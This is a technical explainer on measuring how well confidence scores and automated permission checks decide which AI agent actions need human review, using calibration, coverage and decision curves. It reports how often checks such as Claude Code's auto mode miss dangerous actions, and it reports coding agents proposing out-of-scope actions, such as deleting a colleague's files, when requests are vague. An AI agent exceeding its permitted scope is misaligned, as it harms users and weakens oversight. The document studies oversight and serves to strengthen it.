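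The other choice is the benchmark. Siegert argues that a constant benchmark is often too weak and can make a forecast look more valuable than it is. In an example with summer temperatures and a related score, the resolution fell by nearly half when the benchmark took the previous year's temperature into account. Similarly, if an overseer of AI agents already knows that deleting files goes wrong more often than reading them, a risk score should be credited only for the information it adds to that.

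### Eight scores on the same model

Alves and Vermeersch tested whether these quantities predict how useful a gate will be. They had the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 answer 10,705 questions. Automatic grading against reference answers marked 81% of its answers correct. They compared eight confidence scores. Five were the probe, the token probability, the judging model, the stated confidence and a typed-decision model, which reads a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. The other three came from classifiers trained to predict correctness from only the text of the passage, question and answer.

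The table gives Alves and Vermeersch's results. The last column is the Brier score after Platt scaling, which they fitted on nine tenths of the answers at a time and applied to the remaining tenth.

| Score | ECE | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Text classifier (XGBoost) | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.191 | 0.10 |
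| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.06 | 0.194 | 0.10 |
| Text classifier (linear) | 0.23 | 0.074 | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.134 | 0.10 |
| Typed-decision model | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Judging model | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Stated confidence has one of the lowest ECEs but by far the lowest resolution. Its values cluster near the model's overall accuracy, so it resembles the constant score A. The typed-decision model is also well calibrated, but its scores cover a wide range, and accuracy rises roughly in step with them. Its resolution is still less than half the probe's, which means it is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

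The probe's raw Brier score is about 0.16, no better than that of a constant confidence of 81%, because its reliability error and resolution nearly cancel out. An evaluator who looked only at the total score would conclude that the probe had learned nothing, even though its AUROC is 0.88.

Two factors explain most of the probe's miscalibration. During training, Alves and Vermeersch gave correct answers less weight because there were more of them, which lowered the probe's confidence. The test questions also had more accepted answers than the training questions, so the grader marked more answers correct. When they graded against a single reference answer, the reliability error fell by about half. Platt scaling reduced the probe's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and its reliability error from 0.07 to 0.0001.

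After rescaling, no score had an ECE above 0.02. The remaining differences in Brier score came almost entirely from resolution, and the probe moved from the middle of the ranking to first place. Brier scores measured after recalibration are therefore the more useful comparison for anyone who has labelled data and plans to recalibrate. The raw Brier score still matters to anyone who has to use the confidence scores without recalibrating them.

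### Coverage at an accuracy target

Alves and Vermeersch also measured how much each score could reduce a reviewer's work. They set a target accuracy, such as 95%, for answers that run without review. Coverage is the largest share of answers the gate can accept, starting with the most confident, while keeping the accuracy of the accepted answers at or above the target.

| Score | 90% target | 95% target | 97% target | 95% target, unfamiliar data |
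|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% | 20.7% |
| Text classifier (XGBoost) | 75.2% | 17.8% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Text classifier (linear) | 74.6% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Token probability | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| Typed-decision model | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Judging model | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
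| Stated confidence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At the 95% target, the probe let 62% of the answers through, including errors that made up about 3% of all answers. Of the answers left for review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% overall, so a reviewer would have spent much more of their time on real errors. The best text classifier let 23% through, and 24% of the answers it left for review were wrong, only slightly above the overall rate.

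Coverage is easier to interpret than resolution, but an accuracy target applies to the average of the accepted actions, while the cost rule's risk threshold applies to each action separately. With a 95% target, B-recalibrated can let 900 of the invented actions run, because only 37 of them (4.1%) are wrong. The 900 include 200 actions with a 15% risk, which pass only because the 700 safer ones bring down the average. If p_t is 5%, those 200 actions should go to review. Letting them run brings the total cost to the equivalent of 840 reviews (100 actual reviews, plus 37 errors worth 20 each), compared with 440 for the gate that follows the cost rule.

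The choice of accuracy target can also reverse a comparison. At 95%, C has a coverage of 94% and B-recalibrated has 90%. At 97%, C's coverage drops to zero because its large group is only 95.4% accurate, while 700 actions can still run under B-recalibrated. The uncalibrated B has the same coverage as B-recalibrated at every target, because coverage depends only on the order of the scores. An overseer who reports coverage should therefore give it for several targets and have a reason for each.

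### Scores with few distinct values

C fails the 97% target because it has only two values. A gate that uses it can review nothing, 60 actions or everything. Actions with the same score must all run or all wait, unless the gate chooses between them at random. This problem is common with scores that a language model states in words. In the experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, stated confidence took 8 values over 10,705 answers, and the judging model's scores took 13. The judging model's coverage was 0.5% at all three targets, because the next lower threshold would have admitted too many errors even for the 90% target. Stated confidence did not reach 90% accuracy even at its highest value.

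Other studies show that these scores are coarse. *Rescaling confidence* found that six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers available to them. On mathematics problems in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), three kinds of stated confidence gave 15 to 22 usable thresholds, compared with 372 for a score read directly from the model.

When a confidence score takes only a few values, a gate can have to set aside many more cases than it would with a finer score. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its answers had exactly 95%. With 23.6% of the reviews set aside, it was 97.9% accurate on the rest. The next threshold set aside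 39.7%, so a gate had to set aside that many to reach 98%. When Merdjanovska and colleagues weighted each possible digit of the stated number by the probability the model gave it, the score took 630 values, and the gate reached 98% by setting aside 28.1%.

A summary measure can hide these steps. One example is the area under the curve that plots accuracy against the share of cases set aside. Some evaluators join the points of this curve with straight lines, as if a gate could operate anywhere between them. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five kinds of score, averaging the results over four data sets. The share of four repeated answers that agreed ranked best when the points were joined with straight lines, but worst when they were joined with steps, which match how a gate can operate.

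Recalibration doesn't help, because two cases with the same score still have the same score afterwards. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) makes this point and also tests asking for more precise numbers. Across 25 combinations of model and data set, stated confidence offered a median of six levels at which a gate could operate. Asking for three decimals added mostly noise and made the ranking of cases worse in all six combinations tested. In one, a measure of ranking quality fell from 0.936 to 0.580.

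More levels are not enough on their own either. Sun and colleagues asked the model ten narrower questions about each case and trained a small classifier to combine the answers. The median number of levels rose from 6 to 228, but the combined score ranked cases better than stated confidence in only 4 of the 25 combinations, and it was worse more often for strong models. They call the number and spread of levels "score resolution", which is different from Murphy's resolution. Murphy's resolution does not show whether a score has too few levels. In the invented data, C has the highest Murphy's resolution but the fewest thresholds of any score except the constant.

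### Does resolution predict coverage?

In Alves and Vermeersch's results, ranking the eight scores by resolution gives almost the same order as ranking them by coverage at the 95% target. The rank correlation, calculated from their published figures, is 0.96. When the scores are instead ranked from best to worst by Brier score before rescaling, the correlation with coverage is about −0.6, so scores that ranked better tended to let less work through. The random forest has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score but the second-highest coverage.

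But only eight scores were tested, all on one set of answers, and resolution is a poor guide to how much their coverage differs. The XGBoost classifier's resolution is only slightly lower than the probe's (0.06 against 0.064), but its coverage is less than a third as large. The typed-decision model and the judging model have the same resolution, 0.029, but at the 90% target one lets through 57.3% of the answers and the other 0.5%.

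The typed-decision model is the clearest example of why relying on the Brier score is risky. It tied with token probability for the lowest raw Brier score of the eight, but its coverage at the 95% target was 0.2%. Coverage at a strict target depends on whether nearly all the highest-scoring answers are right, while the Brier score and resolution average over the whole set. AUROC has the same weakness. It was 0.80 for token probability and all three text classifiers, whose coverage ranged from 9.0% to 22.7%.

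The 0.2% figure is unreliable because it represents only about 20 answers. Alves and Vermeersch repeated the analysis, choosing each threshold on nine tenths of the answers and applying it to the rest. The typed-decision model's average coverage rose to 2.1%, while the probe's barely changed, from 62.1% to 61.9%. Some thresholds were also too lenient when applied to new answers. The linear text classifier's threshold was chosen for 97% accuracy but achieved only 94.2%, so its error rate was nearly double the 3% an overseer would have planned for.

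A larger comparison supports the importance of ranking. In *Zuse*, Imam (2026) tested three typed-decision models on 11 sources of questions in European languages and calculated the share of decisions each could automate with at most 5% errors. Across model and source combinations, this share had a rank correlation of 0.98 with AUROC and 0.91 with accuracy. On a test of grammar in Nordic languages, the largest model was right 72.6% of the time, but only 8% of its decisions could be automated within that error limit. On Swiss court rulings, it was right 78.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always answered no, and only 1.5% of its decisions could be automated. Imam founded the company that sells the models. The study did not calculate resolution, and its sources differ greatly in difficulty, which affects both AUROC and the share that can be automated. The correlation may therefore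 be weaker when comparing different scores on the same task.

### Unfamiliar questions

All of these measures describe how a score performs on the data used to test it. Alves and Vermeersch also applied their eight scores, without retraining, to 8,724 answers from six other question-answering data sets, where the model was right 65% of the time. The probe still ranked answers better than the other scores did on all six, with an average AUROC of 0.82. But its coverage at the 95% target fell from 62% to 21%, and no other score's coverage exceeded 0.4%.

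Even the 21% assumes that the overseer can choose a new threshold using graded answers from the new data. With the threshold left at 0.5, the accuracy of the answers the probe let through fell from 95% to 88%, so the error rate more than doubled. Accuracy ranged from 94% on one data set to 75% on another. Alves and Vermeersch could not separate the effect of harder questions from that of a change in the scores. Imam had a similar result on a smaller scale. A threshold chosen for 5% errors on one half of an English test produced 8.9% on the other half. A threshold chosen the same way on the second half produced 2.4% on the first, which would have sent more decisions to review than necessary.

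Imam also found that the direction of miscalibration depended on the task. All three models were overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident on grammar, so no single temperature could correct both. Changing the language made little difference when the task stayed the same.

### From answers to agents

The experiment by Alves and Vermeersch used one small model and no agent actions. On the 164 questions in the main test that came without a passage, the judging model had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.66 against 0.62), but the sample was too small to rank them. The grader could compare every answer with a reference answer, but many agent actions have no such reference, and whether an action was right may depend on what the user wanted or what happens several steps later. Alves and Vermeersch work for a consulting company that funded the study, and they have not released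 their code. The size of the probe's advantage is therefore uncertain for agents, but the arithmetic that separates calibration from resolution applies to any score with known outcomes.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measured calibration and discrimination for agents built on 15 models. The agents rated their own confidence after each task on GAIA and on τ-bench, a customer service simulation in which they issue refunds and change bookings. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. Discrimination also generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models, so better-calibrated agents were not always better at recognising which of their results needed a check.

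Rabanser and colleagues rate an agent's overall predictability as one minus its Brier score. This combines calibration and discrimination, but it also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If an agent's success rate rises from 50% to 80% and its confidence always equals that rate, its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.16, even though its confidence is still useless for choosing which tasks to check. The Brier skill score removes this effect by dividing the Brier score by the uncertainty and subtracting the result from one. It is zero for that agent at both success rates. In the invented data, it is zero for A, 0.10 for B, 0.38 for B-recalibrated and 0.51 for C.

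## Decision curves: the net benefit of reviewing flagged actions

Unlike ECE and the Brier score, net benefit depends on how much harm errors do to the overseer and how much effort reviews take. It counts the errors a gate catches at a given risk threshold and subtracts the needless reviews, weighted according to that threshold. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds.

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curves for medicine in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They wanted to judge predictive models by their clinical consequences, using only the models' test data. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, count close to 2,000 papers a year that use the term "decision curve analysis" in their abstracts.

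They also give an example in which the older measures could not show whether doctors should use either of two models. Both models predicted whether a biopsy would find prostate cancer in men with a suspicious blood test. One had an AUROC of 0.67 but was somewhat miscalibrated, and the other had an AUROC of 0.61. The decision curves showed that neither model was better than doing a biopsy on every man unless the risk threshold was above 30%, and few men would accept that much risk of cancer without having a biopsy.

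### From the cost rule to net benefit

In agent oversight, a wrong action takes the place of the disease, and a review takes the place of the biopsy or treatment. The formula for net benefit then follows from the cost rule. Suppose that, out of n actions, a gate flags TP wrong ones and FP right ones. Without the gate, each of the TP errors would have cost c_w. With it, the overseer pays c_l for every flagged action. The saving is

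TP × c_w − (TP + FP) × c_l = TP × (c_w − c_l) − FP × c_l.

Dividing by n × (c_w − c_l) turns this into a number of caught errors per action. Because p_t = c_l/c_w, the weight on needless reviews, c_l/(c_w − c_l), equals the odds of the risk threshold:

Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p_t/(1 − p_t).

With a p_t of 5%, an uncaught error is as harmful as 20 reviews. Catching it saves the equivalent of only 19, because catching it takes one review. A needless review therefore cancels 1/19 of the benefit of a caught error. Medical papers usually describe a threshold by the net figure, 19 in this case, rather than the full 20. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below it. He considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The cost rule would count the missed cancer as equal to five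 biopsies, because it includes the biopsy needed to find the cancer.

Net benefit is easiest to read as a number of errors caught. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that a net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven true cases per 100 patients with no unnecessary interventions. Multiplying net benefit by (1 − p_t)/p_t converts it into a number of reviews. At a p_t of 5%, a gate with a net benefit of 0.07 saves the equivalent of 1.33 reviews per action compared with no oversight.

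### The two defaults

An overseer can do without a score by reviewing nothing or by reviewing everything. Reviewing nothing has a net benefit of zero. If o is the overall error rate, reviewing everything has a net benefit of

o − (1 − o) × p_t/(1 − p_t).

The net benefit of reviewing every action is positive when the threshold p_t is below the overall error rate and negative when it is above. The agent in the invented data is wrong 10% of the time, so reviewing everything is better than reviewing nothing at any threshold below 10%. A score is worth using only if it has a higher net benefit than both of these defaults.

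The comparison that matters in practice may depend on what people do now. Anthropic's post on auto mode describes the check, with its 17% miss rate, as a substantial improvement for someone who has been running Claude Code with all permission prompts switched off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

If the current practice is to review everything, a gate's advantage is easier to see as the number of reviews avoided. In a hypothetical biopsy study by Vickers and colleagues (2019), using a model at a threshold of 10% was equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any more cancers.

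### The invented scores compared

At a p_t of 5%, a gate using B-recalibrated flags 300 of the 1,000 invented actions. Of those 300, 93 are wrong and 207 are right, so the net benefit is 0.093 − 0.207/19, or 0.082. The table gives the net benefit of each score at four thresholds.

| Strategy | p_t = 2% | p_t = 5% | p_t = 20% | p_t = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review everything | 0.082 | 0.053 | −0.125 | −0.800 |
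| A | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| B-recalibrated | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.026 |
| C | 0.082 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.054 |

Score A never improves on the defaults because it always gives the same result as one of them. It flags every action when p_t is below 10% and none when p_t is above 10%. Score B also flags every action at 2% and 5%, so it does no better there, but it is useful at 20% and 50%.

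The best score depends on the threshold. B-recalibrated has a higher net benefit than C for thresholds between 1% and 15%, and C is better from there up to 95%. Outside this range the two gates make the same decisions. Just below the 15% threshold, B-recalibrated flags 300 actions and C flags 60, and the 240 additional reviews catch 36 more errors. Just above it, B-recalibrated flags 100 actions, 40 more than C, and catches six more errors. In both cases 15% of the additional reviews catch an error, so they are worth doing only if p_t is below 15%.

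This explains why AUROC and the Brier score disagreed about these two scores. AUROC compares every wrong action with every right one. C gives 43 errors the same score as 897 of the 900 right actions, while B-recalibrated leaves only seven errors in its lowest group. Finding the extra errors is most valuable when errors do a lot of harm and p_t is low. The Brier score covers all thresholds from 0 to 1, and C has the higher net benefit across 80 of those 100 percentage points. An overseer with a p_t of 5% who chose by Brier score would pick the worse score, as would an overseer with a p_t of 50% who chose by AUROC.

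### Why a score falls below a default

Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, shows that two error rates are enough to tell whether a score beats the defaults. If s is the share of actions that the gate flags, rearranging the formula gives

Net benefit = s/(1 − p_t) × (error rate among flagged actions − p_t).

The gate is better than reviewing nothing exactly when the error rate among the flagged actions is above p_t. Its advantage over reviewing everything is

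(1 − s)/(1 − p_t) × (p_t − error rate among unflagged actions),

which is positive exactly when the error rate among the unflagged actions is below p_t. Anyone with labelled actions can check both conditions without drawing a curve.

At a threshold of 5%, for example, C only just beats reviewing everything, because the 940 actions it lets through have an error rate of 4.6%, just under the threshold. The 700 actions that B-recalibrated lets through have an error rate of 1%.

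Hoessly's conditions also show how miscalibration does harm. A score that overstates risk flags too many safe actions. Score B did worse than no score at a threshold of 35%, and would do so at any threshold between 31% and 40%, because only 31% of the 300 actions it flags there are wrong. If a score understates risk, it lets too many wrong actions through. For example, if all of B-recalibrated's stated risks were divided by ten, a gate with a p_t of 2% would flag only the riskiest 100 actions, although 4.1% of the rest are wrong. Its net benefit would be 0.062, below the 0.082 for reviewing everything.

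A calibrated score avoids both problems, at least on average over many actions, but Hoessly shows that it can still do harm within subgroups. In one example, a model gives 50 patients a risk of 80% and another 50 a risk of 20%, both figures are correct overall, and the threshold for treatment is 50%. But the ten men in the high-risk group have a true risk of only 40%, so treating them is a mistake. The ten women in the low-risk group have a true risk of 60% and should have been treated. The same could happen with an agent whose score is too high for database queries and too low for file deletions, and a single decision curve for both kinds of action would hide these errors.

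The condition for unflagged actions also applies to gates with accuracy targets. If a gate lets through as many actions as it can while keeping them 95% accurate, about 5% of those actions will be wrong. For an overseer with a p_t of 5%, that gate is no better than reviewing everything, because the harm from the errors it lets through offsets the effort saved on reviews.

Hoessly suggests plotting the error rate among flagged cases against the threshold, alongside the decision curve. At high thresholds, decision curves tend to bunch near zero and become hard to tell apart. At a 50% threshold, B-recalibrated and C differ by only 0.028 in net benefit, but 63% of the actions flagged by B-recalibrated are wrong, compared with 95% for C.

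### What recalibration is worth

Recalibration doesn't help an overseer who tunes the cut-off on labelled actions, because score B with a cut-off of 25% flags the same 300 actions as B-recalibrated at 5%. But if an overseer calculates a p_t of 5% from costs and uses it directly as the cut-off, recalibration raises the net benefit from 0.053 to 0.082. It saves 700 reviews but misses seven more errors, for a net gain equivalent to saving 560 reviews.

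A tuned cut-off is correct for only one threshold p_t. If the loss from an error changes, someone has to use the labelled data again to find a new cut-off. Once recalibrated, the same score can be used at any p_t without retuning.

Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, propose showing this gain on the graph by adding a second line to a score's ordinary decision curve. The new line plots the best net benefit that any cut-off could achieve at each threshold. The gap between the lines is the most that recalibration alone could add. For score B, the upper line is the decision curve of B-recalibrated, and the gap is 0.007 at 2%, 0.029 at 5%, 0.013 at 20% and zero at 50%.

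The gap is measured on the same data used to choose the best cut-offs, so it can be larger than it would be on new actions. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) prove that remapping a score can make it calibrated without lowering the area under its net benefit curve, measured at a fixed set of thresholds. Their proof has a similar limit, because it covers only the training data. They also train a score to maximise net benefit at thresholds chosen in advance, instead of training it for accuracy and checking its usefulness afterwards.

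### Comparing different thresholds

Computer scientists have their own version of the decision curve, called a cost curve. It plots the losses from wrong decisions, so lower is better. Millard and colleagues compare decision curves with one type, the Brier curve, which also sets the cut-off equal to p_t. Its loss is

2 × [(1 − p_t) × missed errors/n + p_t × needless reviews/n].

Dividing this loss by 2(1 − p_t) and subtracting the result from the overall error rate gives the net benefit. At any one threshold, the score with the lowest loss therefore has the highest net benefit.

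Net benefit and the Brier curve can give different comparisons of gains across thresholds. Net benefit counts a caught error as 1 at every threshold and changes only the weight of a needless review, while the Brier curve keeps the sum of the two weights constant. Recalibrating score B raises net benefit by 0.029 at a threshold of 5% and by 0.062 at 35%, so it looks about twice as valuable at the higher threshold. On the Brier curve, the gains are 0.056 and 0.080. If a review takes the same effort at both thresholds, recalibration saves more at 5% (560 reviews) than at 35% (114 reviews).

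The right comparison depends on why the threshold differs. Millard and colleagues find that the assumptions behind decision curves and Brier curves each hold only in special cases. Someone overseeing an AI agent may have a lower threshold for a live database than for a test copy because an error in the live database does more damage, while the review takes about as long. Treating a caught error as equally valuable in both cases would understate the benefit of protecting the live database.

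For the same reason, an overseer cannot use a decision curve to choose a threshold. Vickers and colleagues (2019) call trying to do so a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding. Some researchers had found that a model did best between 30% and 40% and concluded that patients should accept treatment at those risks. C has the highest net benefit between 15% and 95%, but that is no reason for someone who needs a p_t of 5% to raise it. Choosing the highest point on the curve doesn't work either, because everyone would end up reviewing everything. As p_t approaches zero, needless reviews count for almost nothing, and the net benefit of reviewing everything approaches the overall error rate, which is the highest value possible.

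The overseer should instead first choose a reasonable range of thresholds, then compare the scores within it. A score that is best across the whole range is the right choice for everyone. The cost examples from Turan and from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave thresholds from 2% to 25%. The curves for B-recalibrated and C cross within that range, so the choice between them depends on whose costs count.

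### Auto mode in Claude Code

A check that returns only yes or no also has a decision curve. It flags the same actions at every threshold, and only the weight on needless reviews changes. Decision curves can therefore compare the two versions of Anthropic's automated check described earlier. The fast stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the slower stage added, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

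The calculation also needs the share of actions that are dangerous, which Anthropic's post doesn't give. If it is 1%, 10,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones. The fast stage catches 93 of them and blocks 842 harmless actions. Both stages together catch 83 and block 40 harmless actions. The table counts blocks instead of reviews, and a net benefit of N is as good as catching N dangerous actions per 10,000 without blocking any harmless ones.

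| Strategy | p_t = 5% (an uncaught error costs 20 blocks) | p_t = 0.5% (an uncaught error costs 200 blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Block everything | −421 | 50 |
| Fast stage only | 49 | 89 |
| Both stages | 81 | 83 |

Adding the slower stage clearly improves the check at a threshold of 5% but makes it slightly worse at 0.5%. The two versions have equal net benefit at about 1.3%, where one uncaught dangerous action is judged as bad as 78 needless blocks.

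Anthropic says that a needless block usually leads to only one retry. Deleting someone's work could easily be worse than 78 retries, which seems to favour using the fast stage alone. But the result depends heavily on the assumed share of dangerous actions. If only one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the two versions are equal when missing a dangerous action is about 780 times as bad as a needless block. Needless blocks also do more harm as they accumulate, because a session returns to manual approval after 20 blocks. If 8.5% of harmless actions are blocked, those blocks alone would reach the limit after about 235 checks.

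The miss rates are uncertain too, because they come from 52 dangerous actions and the two versions differ by about five. All 52 had been stopped by an employee or flagged afterwards, and mistakes that nobody noticed may be harder to catch. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement doesn't include a new rate of needless blocks, so the comparison can't be updated.

OpenAI reports that Auto-review, a similar check in its coding tool Codex, approved 99.1% of the actions that came up for approval in a sample of internal use from March 2026. The approval rate isn't enough to calculate net benefit, because it doesn't separate needless blocks from justified ones. But needless blocks can't have affected more than the remaining 0.9% of actions, so with a p_t of 5% they would lower net benefit by at most 0.0005.

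### Three permission checks on ambiguous requests

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts needed to apply Hoessly's conditions to three deployed checks. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and made many of the requests deliberately vague. In one, a user asked the agent to remove outdated files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved it, although the reference answer allowed deleting only the user's own. Yang and colleagues labelled an action out of scope if it affected anything outside the permitted set.

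| Permission check | Blocked actions that were out of scope | Allowed actions that were out of scope | Thresholds at which it beats both defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 30 (37%) | 13 of 46 (28%) | 28% to 37% |
| Codex | 6 of 18 (33%) | 78 of 182 (43%) | None |
| Qwen Code | 7 of 22 (32%) | 28 of 62 (45%) | None |

The check in Claude Code does better than both defaults only in a narrow range of thresholds. For Codex and Qwen Code, the actions that the check allowed were more often out of scope than those it blocked, so at every threshold one default or the other does better than the check. These differences could be due to chance, because Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that any of the checks distinguished in-scope from out-of-scope actions.

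Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so the checks had little chance of identifying them. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and reran the checks on the same actions. By the published rates, about 96% of the actions that each check blocked were now out of scope. Among the actions allowed, about 4% were out of scope for Claude Code's check and 13% for the other two. Claude Code's check would then beat both defaults at any threshold from 4% to 96%.

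Clearer requests also changed what the agents did. When they repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. A check cannot have a net benefit above zero when there are no such actions to block, however accurate it is. Claude Code's check still blocked about 6% of the permitted actions in these runs, which made it slightly worse than no check.

### Assumptions behind the curve

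These results show how strongly net benefit depends on the error rate. A decision curve is valid for an agent in use only if it makes errors as often as it did in the test. Evaluators can correct for a known difference by writing net benefit in terms of rates:

Net benefit = o × share of errors caught − (1 − o) × share of right actions flagged × p_t/(1 − p_t).

Suppose a new version of the invented agent is wrong 2% of the time instead of 10%, and the gates still catch the same share of errors and flag the same share of right actions. The curves for B-recalibrated and C then cross at about 3% instead of 15%. An overseer with a p_t of 5% should switch from B-recalibrated to C, although neither score separates errors from right actions any better or worse than before.

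The correction isn't enough if the shares themselves change. The check in Claude Code blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's own traffic and 37% of permitted ones in the test by Yang and colleagues. The versions and underlying models differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the test's vague requests.

Net benefit also assumes that reviewing a wrong action always prevents the error, although reviewers often fail to prevent it. It treats all errors as equally harmful and counts each action separately. But one mistake by an agent can lead to several others, so catching it early may prevent more than one error. Reviews may also affect each other, since a reviewer's hundredth decision of the day may be slower or less careful than the first.

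The basic formula ignores the cost of producing the score, but Vickers and colleagues (2019) describe a correction. The decision-maker decides the maximum number of cases they would test to find one true case if the test were perfect, then subtracts the inverse of that number from the net benefit. If an overseer would pay for at most 1,000 calls to a perfect judging model to catch one error, the deduction is 0.001. This is small compared with B-recalibrated's net benefit of 0.082 at a 5% threshold. But C's net benefit at that threshold is only 0.004 higher than that of reviewing everything, so C would lose a quarter of its advantage.

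### Decision curves for agent gates

No published study appears to have drawn a decision curve for an agent's gate. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends decision curves for medical predictions that lead to a clearly specified action, such as a further test. It recommends calibration measures where an agent's confidence triggers escalation to a doctor. But escalation is also a specified action with a threshold, so a decision curve would suit it equally well.

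Existing studies come close to plotting a decision curve. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju plotted how often a model escalates at different levels of accuracy, and read off the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. This gives the threshold the model acts on, but not the benefit of its escalations. Turan tried a range of thresholds on 125 labelled agent actions and reported the one with the lowest total cost, and the lowest false-alarm rate a gate could achieve without missing anything. The same data would be enough for a decision curve, but Turan deliberately chose hard cases, so 83 of the 125 actions (66%) needed approval or blocking. At that error rate, reviewing everything is better than reviewing nothing for any threshold below 66%. A curve for ordinary use would need the correction for a lower error rate.

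The coverage figures published by Alves and Vermeersch give a few points on such a curve, although for answers to questions rather than agent actions. At a p_t of 5%, a missed error counts as much as 20 reviews. At the 97% accuracy target, each unchecked answer therefore saves one review but has an expected loss of 0.6 reviews, for a net saving of 0.4. The probe let 38.2% of answers through at this target, a net saving of about 15 reviews per 100 answers compared with reviewing everything. Token probability saves about three, the random forest about two and stated confidence none. At the 95% target, the expected loss equals the one review saved, so there is no net saving.

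## One number for many thresholds

Decision curves can cross, as those of B-recalibrated and C do at 15%. An overseer who knows p_t can compare the two scores at that threshold. If the threshold is uncertain, or one score has to serve several uses, the overseer has to average over thresholds, and the result depends on how much weight each one gets. The Brier score and several other common measures are such averages with built-in weights.

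### Regret at a single threshold

Flores and colleagues measure how much worse a gate does than an overseer who knows in advance which actions are wrong. They set the loss from an uncaught error to 1, so a review costs c, which is the same number as the risk threshold p_t. A needless review wastes c. A missed error costs 1 when a review would have cost only c, so it wastes 1 − c. The regret at c is therefore

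R(c) = c × needless reviews/n + (1 − c) × missed errors/n.

At a threshold of 5%, B-recalibrated causes 207 needless reviews and misses 7 errors per 1,000 actions, so its regret is 0.05 × 0.207 + 0.95 × 0.007 = 0.017. This is as bad as 17 uncaught errors per 1,000 actions. C causes only 3 needless reviews but misses 43 errors, so its regret is 0.041. R(c) is half the loss on the Brier curve, so at any one threshold it ranks scores in the same order as net benefit.

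A gate's accuracy is the share of actions it handles correctly, which equals 1 − 2R(0.5). Comparing gates by accuracy therefore assumes that an uncaught error is only twice as bad as a review. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found that at two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that tested a yes-or-no classifier reported its accuracy.

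### The Brier score as an average of regret

To see how the Brier score averages regret, consider one action with a stated risk of p. If the action is wrong, the gate misses it at every threshold above p, and each miss wastes 1 − c. Giving all thresholds from 0 to 1 equal weight, the average regret is

∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2.

If the action is right, the gate reviews it needlessly at every threshold up to p, and each review wastes c:

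∫ from 0 to p of c dc = p²/2.

Both results are half the squared error, so the average regret over all thresholds is half the Brier score. An action with a stated risk of 40% has an average regret of 0.18 if it is wrong and 0.08 if it is right.

Flores and colleagues trace the result to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. They state it without the factor of two, although their proof ends with twice the average regret. The omission doesn't affect which score ranks first, but anyone converting a Brier score into errors or reviews has to halve it. Millard and colleagues avoid the problem by making the two costs add up to 2 instead of 1, so the area under their Brier curve is the full Brier score.

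In the invented data, average regret is lower for C (0.022) than for B-recalibrated (0.028), even though B-recalibrated is better at the low thresholds appropriate when errors are serious.

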